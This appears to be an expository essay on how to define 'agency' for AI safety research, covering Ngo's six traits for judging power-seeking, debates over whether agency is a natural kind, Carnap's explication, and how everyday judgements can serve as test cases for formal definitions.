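Ngo proposed six traits as a starting point for judging whether advanced AI systems might seek power over people.

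| Trait | What it involves | Example of a system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | A model of physics that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answering program restricted to one form of plan |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a rule whatever happens |
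| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | An agent concerned only with small events nearby |
| Coherence | Being united behind a single plan | A person torn between two aims |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans when circumstances change | An agent that can only carry out its first plan |

Each trait comes in degrees. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a navigation program has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Rating the traits separately gives more information than a single scale of agency, since two systems can fall short in different ways. But the list does not show how to compare a system that plans well and adapts badly with one that does the opposite. Anyone who needed a yes-or-no answer, for instance to decide whether a law applies to a system, would have to choose weights and a cut-off, as in the bird formula.

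The list also describes something narrower than the everyday concept. Infants attribute goals to circles that show no sign of self-awareness, and most people would call a dog an agent even though it doesn't plan years ahead. Ngo chose the traits for their bearing on the dangers of AI, so this narrowness is not a fault, but evidence about how people recognise agents can neither confirm nor refute the list. Another researcher replied to Ngo that there probably is a basic concept of goal-directedness, close to the human kind, which researchers could identify first and then adapt to problems such as AI safety.

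### Whether agency is a natural kind

In 2026 a writer on AI safety argued that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than the interests of the people who use it. In the everyday sense, agents are things enough like us that we can predict them by asking what we would do in their place. This usually works between people, but an AI system may make decisions so differently that our predictions are wrong. The writer compared agency to a person's identity over time, which the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a useful summary of other facts, but one that can fail in unusual cases.

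The writer is mainly concerned that people who treat agency as a natural kind tend to assume that a true agent maximises utility and that all known agents are imperfect versions of this ideal. One argument for the ideal is that a trader can exploit anyone whose preferences do not fit it by offering a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. The writer objects that this argument assumes people can rank every pair of options.

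Suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, and a good lawyer than a bad one, but finds the two careers too different to rank. If they swapped careers freely, they could go from good writer to lawyer to bad writer and end up worse off. They can avoid this without ranking writing against law by refusing any swap that isn't a clear improvement.

One reader objected that, on a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in science, and agency meets that standard as well as many concepts in biology do. The writer conceded that people's interests help determine which boundaries seem clear, so "natural kind" may not be a natural kind either. The same reader also objected that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality, and that many accounts of agency do not depend on it. Another reader argued that evolution makes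 agency a natural concept for any organism that can sense, move and manipulate things.

A third reader argued that thinking of AI systems as goal-directed is very useful for foreseeing how they could go wrong. The writer answered that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the atomic bomb to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This was good safety advice, though uranium has no goals. But thinking about uranium this way did not change it, whereas what people say about AI systems can enter their training data and affect how they behave. The reader later added that companies have strong commercial reasons to build goal-directed systems, whatever safety researchers prefer. The writer replied that this leaves out other motives, because people in companies also care about things like status and the good of others, and that making AI safe is a social problem as well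 as a technical one.

The objection about rationality is the most damaging, because the everyday concept does not require anything like perfect utility maximisation. People readily see a goal in a ball that jumps higher than it needs to. However, evidence supports the writer's broader warning that the everyday concept can mislead people when they apply it to AI. For example, learning that the fictional assistant Corion acts independently led people to credit it with more feeling. That inference is reasonable for animals, but nobody has shown that it is reliable for software.

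### Replacing the everyday concept

A researcher who doubts that the everyday concept of an agent can be defined exactly can still replace it with one that can. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. In a 1950 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The old concept is called the explicandum and the new one the explicatum.

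Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A concept is fruitful if it is useful in a theory, for instance by appearing in general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the old one, while the other three requirements ensure it is an improvement. Simplicity matters least and is used to choose among candidates that meet the other requirements.

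Replacing "warmer" with "higher in temperature" shows how this works. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, but on a cold day a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Physicists do not regard this as a counterexample to their concept, because they have exact rules for applying it with thermometers and it appears in simple laws, such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume.

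By this standard, a formal definition of agency can disagree with some everyday judgements, as long as it agrees with most of the clear ones and is useful to researchers. Brun (2015) argues that explication is better described as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes, and that it is a confusion to think of explications as definitions. Unlike a report of how people use a word, an explication is not false just because people use the word differently, but it can be useless or have too little to do with the original concept.

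Wittgenstein, whose remarks on games inspired the research on typicality, may have held a similar view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he meant that people who use a category such as games impose a definition on it that suits their goals, not that family resemblance defines the category.

The choice of purpose matters because whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task (De Benedetto, 2023). De Benedetto also says that explication traditionally has two steps, and that the first is to clarify what the old concept means. For agency, this means deciding whether the concept to be replaced is that of looking alive, pursuing a goal, or being able to plan and exercise self-control. No single definition could closely match all three, since a thing can have one without the others.

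Shah's comment on jbkjr's post shows how a concept can suit one task and not another. Shah accepted the intentional stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency, but doubted its predictions in new situations. jbkjr replied that one could require the stance to work in those situations too, but agreed that this would take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

Another commenter there said that people who try to define goals without a particular task in mind choose properties that seem to fit most things with goals, then add a condition when someone finds a case that the definition wrongly includes. For example, printing every number that meets 20 conditions and none of 300 exceptions hardly sounds like a goal, but it seems more like one if the law requires the analysis. The commenter concluded that the process is not really objective. A stated task would at least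 give people a reason to stop adding conditions, because they could ignore any odd case that makes no difference to the task.

This freedom can also be abused, because a theorist who may dismiss any inconvenient judgement as unimportant could defend almost any formula. The definition therefore has to stay similar to the ordinary concept. A definition that counted rocks as agents and people as non-agents would not define agency, whatever theorems we could prove about it.

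### Whether researchers are confused or agency is many-sided

Researchers in agent foundations, who study agency mathematically in the hope of making advanced AI safe, often say that "we are confused about agency". The essay *We are confused about agency* questions this claim. It argues that "confused" suggests researchers lack even the right concepts, when fields such as statistics, economics and game theory already have an extensive literature on agency and share powerful tools such as probability theory. The essay states about 65 percent confidence that "confused" is the wrong description.

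The author thinks agency resembles life. Living things share much, including DNA and a history of natural selection, but use many different mechanisms. Agency may likewise be intricate and varied without being mysterious. The author accepts that researchers are confused about particular questions, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it, but thinks they should name those questions instead of claiming a general confusion.

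One reader replied that researchers can have a working theory and still be confused. Physicists before Einstein could make accurate predictions about space and time, and the problems with their theory pointed to a better one. The limitations of expected utility theory may also point to a better theory. The author answered that physics is a special case, and that there is no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited time and computing power.

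Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with life. Biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal, yet they lacked one of their field's most important ideas. This is a good reason not to assume that agency will always look as varied as it does now, but it isn't evidence that a unifying idea exists, since people would also have only partial theories if there were no such idea to find.

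Psychology cannot settle this dispute. People seem to draw on several ideas when they judge agency, but a unified theory of agency could still be correct. People judge warmth by touch, by the sight of steam and by whether butter melts, and all of these signs turned out to depend on a single quantity, temperature.

### Using everyday judgements in formal work

Everyday judgements can help with an explication by providing test cases, and clear cases are the best ones. Ngöbe adults and American students agreed about people, animals and a tote bag, so a definition that gets these wrong probably defines a different concept. Plants are a poor test because people disagree about them, and no definition can match conflicting judgements. Theorists could choose test cases using the procedure in *Natural categories*, in which people judged the same items twice. They would keep the items on which people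 agree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

Pairs of cases are more informative than single ones. In the barrier experiment, both groups of infants saw the same jump, but the rectangle blocked the way for only one group. A definition based only on movement cannot distinguish the two cases. A ball steered by a hidden magnet and a ball that steers itself could also follow the same path, so comparing them would test whether a definition depends on what produces the behaviour.

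Experiments also suggest that efficiency under constraints is a good candidate for part of a definition, because infants are sensitive to it in their first year and models of inverse planning already express it mathematically. But it cannot be enough by itself. Water takes a direct route downhill and flows around stones, yet few people in the American sample would call a stream an agent. A thirsty animal will climb a small rise to reach a pond, but a stream will not flow up one to reach lower ground on the other side. A definition could also require that a thing accept a temporary setback, or find a new route when its usual one is blocked.

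Finally, some everyday judgements are mistakes. Laurence and Margolis imagine a woman in the Amazon who mistakes a vine for a snake. If whatever people classify as a snake were a snake, she could not be wrong. The people who saw randomly moving darts hunt their cursor were also wrong, as were those who overlooked a wolf approaching at an angle. A formal definition need not reproduce these errors, or people's tendency to see more life in things that move faster.

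One way to tell a mistake from a different concept is to ask whether people would change their minds if they knew the facts. The woman would stop calling the vine a snake once she saw it up close. Participants who learned how the darts worked would presumably stop saying the darts were hunting, even if the darts still appeared to hunt. But an American student and a Ngöbe farmer could both know how a seedling bends toward the light and still disagree about whether it is an agent. In such cases there may be no error, and a theorist has to choose the concept that suits the task and justify the choice.
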